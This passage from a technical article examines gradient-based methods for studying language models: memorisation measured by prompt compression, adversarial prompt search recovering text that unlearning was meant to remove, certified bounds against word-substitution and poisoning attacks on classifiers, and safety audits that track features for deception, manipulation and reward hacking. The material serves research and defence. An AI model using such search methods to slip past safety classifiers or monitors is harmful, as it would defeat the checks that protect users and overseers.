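Counting shows, without relying on a search, that almost no random string has a shorter prompt that produces it. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to only one output. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most one random string in about 50,000 can have a shorter prompt. This argument doesn't apply to the news sentences because they aren't random, so the claim that they have no shorter prompts depends on a search that failed to find any.

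A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data. When ChatGPT paraphrased the famous quotations, 11% of the paraphrases had a ratio above 1, perhaps because some stayed close to the originals. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a model can count from 1 to 1,000 in response to a short instruction, without having memorised the sequence.

The measure is most useful for showing that a model still retains a text. In one test, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on questions and answers about fictional authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this unlearning, the model no longer gave any of those answers word for word when asked the questions. But the search still found short prompts that produced a considerable share of them.

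They also tested a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An attack that contained no information about the right answers elicited 57% of those answers before the unlearning and 50% afterwards. Nearly as much of the text was compressible after the unlearning as before.

A fall in the ratio would not be enough to support the opposite conclusion, that unlearning worked. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a model with and without an instruction not to give famous quotations. The average ratio for five quotations was 4.74 in one condition and 6.54 in the other, even though the weights were identical and the model had neither gained nor lost any knowledge. A better test of removal would run the same search on a model that never saw the text and check whether the results match.

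Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated their main memorisation tests with a random search instead of GCG. The prompts it found were somewhat longer, but quotations, ordinary training text and unseen text differed in the same way. These differences therefore don't come from the gradient being more accurate for famous quotations than for other text.

### Parts that look unimportant

A small estimated effect is weak evidence that a token, component or document doesn't matter, as the misjudged attention head in GPT-2 showed. Exact tests of one part at a time can also miss parts that matter, for example when a prompt states a fact twice or two training documents have the same content.

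An investigator who claims that a token is unimportant has to say which edits the claim covers and show that none of them matters. With certified bounds, the investigator can show this without trying every edit. The simplest kind, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper limits for each number the network computes under any allowed edit.

In the soup example, the four possible tokens have embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−2, 0), so $x$ is between −2 and 1 and $y$ is between 0 and 1. Then $x^2$ is between 0 and 4, and the loss, $x^2 - y + 3$, is between 2 and 7. The gradient predicted that "blue" would lower the loss from 4 to −2, which is impossible because it is below the lower bound of 2.

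Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used this method on classifiers of film reviews. An edit could replace every word with one of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ possible versions. They also attacked the classifiers with a search that needs no gradient. The true share of reviews that a classifier gets right in every version must lie between the two results:

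| Training | Certified by the bound | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To make the bound tight | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the bound settles the question almost completely. Computing it for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But the training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. For the classifier in the middle row, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

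The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, not insertions, deletions or words outside the lists, so it would not rule out the arbitrary token sequences that GCG produces.

### Why the bounds don't reach large models

Interval bounds treat numbers as if they varied independently, and the resulting error grows with each layer. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$. Two such layers restore the original numbers, so after ten layers each number has the same range as at the start. But the interval calculation widens the range by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every layer, so the computed range is 32 times the true width after ten layers and about 1,000 times after twenty.

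*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed tighter bounds for transformers by accounting for how attention multiplies varying numbers together. These methods still worked only at a small scale. The transformer in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) had one layer and internal vectors of 64 numbers, while Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that plain interval bounds were too loose to give any result for BERT.

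In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) wanted to guarantee that three classifiers would block toxic prompts. The largest was built on Llama-3.1-8B. Bounds through the whole network would still have been too loose, so they checked only the last step, which turns the final internal state into a verdict. They drew boxes around the internal states of 10,000 known toxic texts and checked whether each classifier would block every point in each box. All three classifiers would let some points through.

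This result is weaker than it sounds because Kezins and colleagues can't convert such a point back into a prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces it. The boxes also fit the largest classifier badly. A single box around its toxic examples contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, works with models of any size because it uses only their outputs. *SAFER* (2020) makes many copies of a text with words randomly replaced by synonyms, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Suppose that swapping one word in the original text for a synonym changes at most 10% of the random copies. If the classifier gives the same answer on 85% of the copies, three swaps can lower that share to 55% at worst, so the most common answer stays the same.

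*CluCERT* (2025) applied this approach to ChatGPT-3.5 for classification and school mathematics. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of copies. It covers only a limited number of synonym swaps, and it applies to the vote, not to the model's answer to a single text.

Voting can also support claims that changing a limited number of training documents wouldn't alter an answer. One method splits the documents into separate groups and trains a model on each. If 80 of 100 models choose one answer and 15 choose another, changing any 32 documents can't alter the result, because each document affects only one vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends such guarantees from classification to generated text, where changing one token affects all the later ones. But the guarantee applies to the combined vote,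 so it doesn't show that a document was unimportant to a single model trained on everything.

### Audits that use gradient attribution

Developers now use gradient estimates when assessing the safety of their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's safety tests and includes a section on its internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of independent notes on the card, Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify "causally important" sparse-autoencoder features. These features represent concepts such as strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

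These scores are estimates, so they still need checking with exact interventions. A feature's label can also misdescribe what the feature means, even when the estimate of its effect is accurate.

Some of the monitoring in such an assessment doesn't depend on gradients. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's training and used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Measuring how active a feature is doesn't require a first-order estimate. But this monitoring can also miss the behaviour if the features are incomplete.

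Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used attribution to study why models produce misaligned text (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). Their earlier method started with the features whose activity changed most after a harmful round of fine-tuning. A feature's activity can change a lot without affecting the output. Gradient attribution accounts for this, but it introduces the first-order error.

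OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* shows why the exact test matters. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers took 1,000 features that had become less active in the misaligned models and increased each one while the model was running. Several restored good behaviour. But decreasing many of the most effective ones in the original model caused little bad behaviour.

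These features weren't chosen by gradient, but the result is still a reason for caution about gradient attribution. At any starting point, a first-order estimate predicts that increasing and decreasing a feature by the same amount will have equal and opposite effects. The two experiments started from different models, so they don't test this prediction directly. They do show that evidence that a feature can restore good behaviour isn't evidence that losing it causes bad behaviour, so auditors have to test the specific change they make a claim about.

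Exact interventions have supported some gradient attributions and contradicted others, as with the two robot models. A reader therefore can't assume that exact interventions would support an audit's attributions.

### Checks to ask for

The first check is to compare tokens chosen using the gradient with random tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) did this for HotFlip in six models, replacing tokens at the same positions with both methods. HotFlip did more damage in every reported comparison, with 5% or 30% of the text altered. Because the positions were the same, the difference came from the choice of tokens. The random baseline also needs as many tries as the search. If a search tests 512 replacements and keeps the best, a single random replacement will look worse even if the gradient is useless.

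A reader should also ask for exact measurements of a sample, including items with small estimates, to look for false negatives. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring neurons all have negligible effects, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scoring neurons matter. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, that could still be more than a hundred, so the sample supports a claim about most low-scoring neurons but not all.

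When a claim rests on a failed search, researchers should repeat the search without gradients. If the second search succeeds, the claim is false. If it also fails, the evidence is stronger only to the extent that the two searches could have found different things. For example, two searches that both add tokens to the end of the same request would miss a weakness that depends on the request's layout, as R2D2's weakness did. Researchers should also run both searches on some cases with a known solution, to show how often each search misses one.
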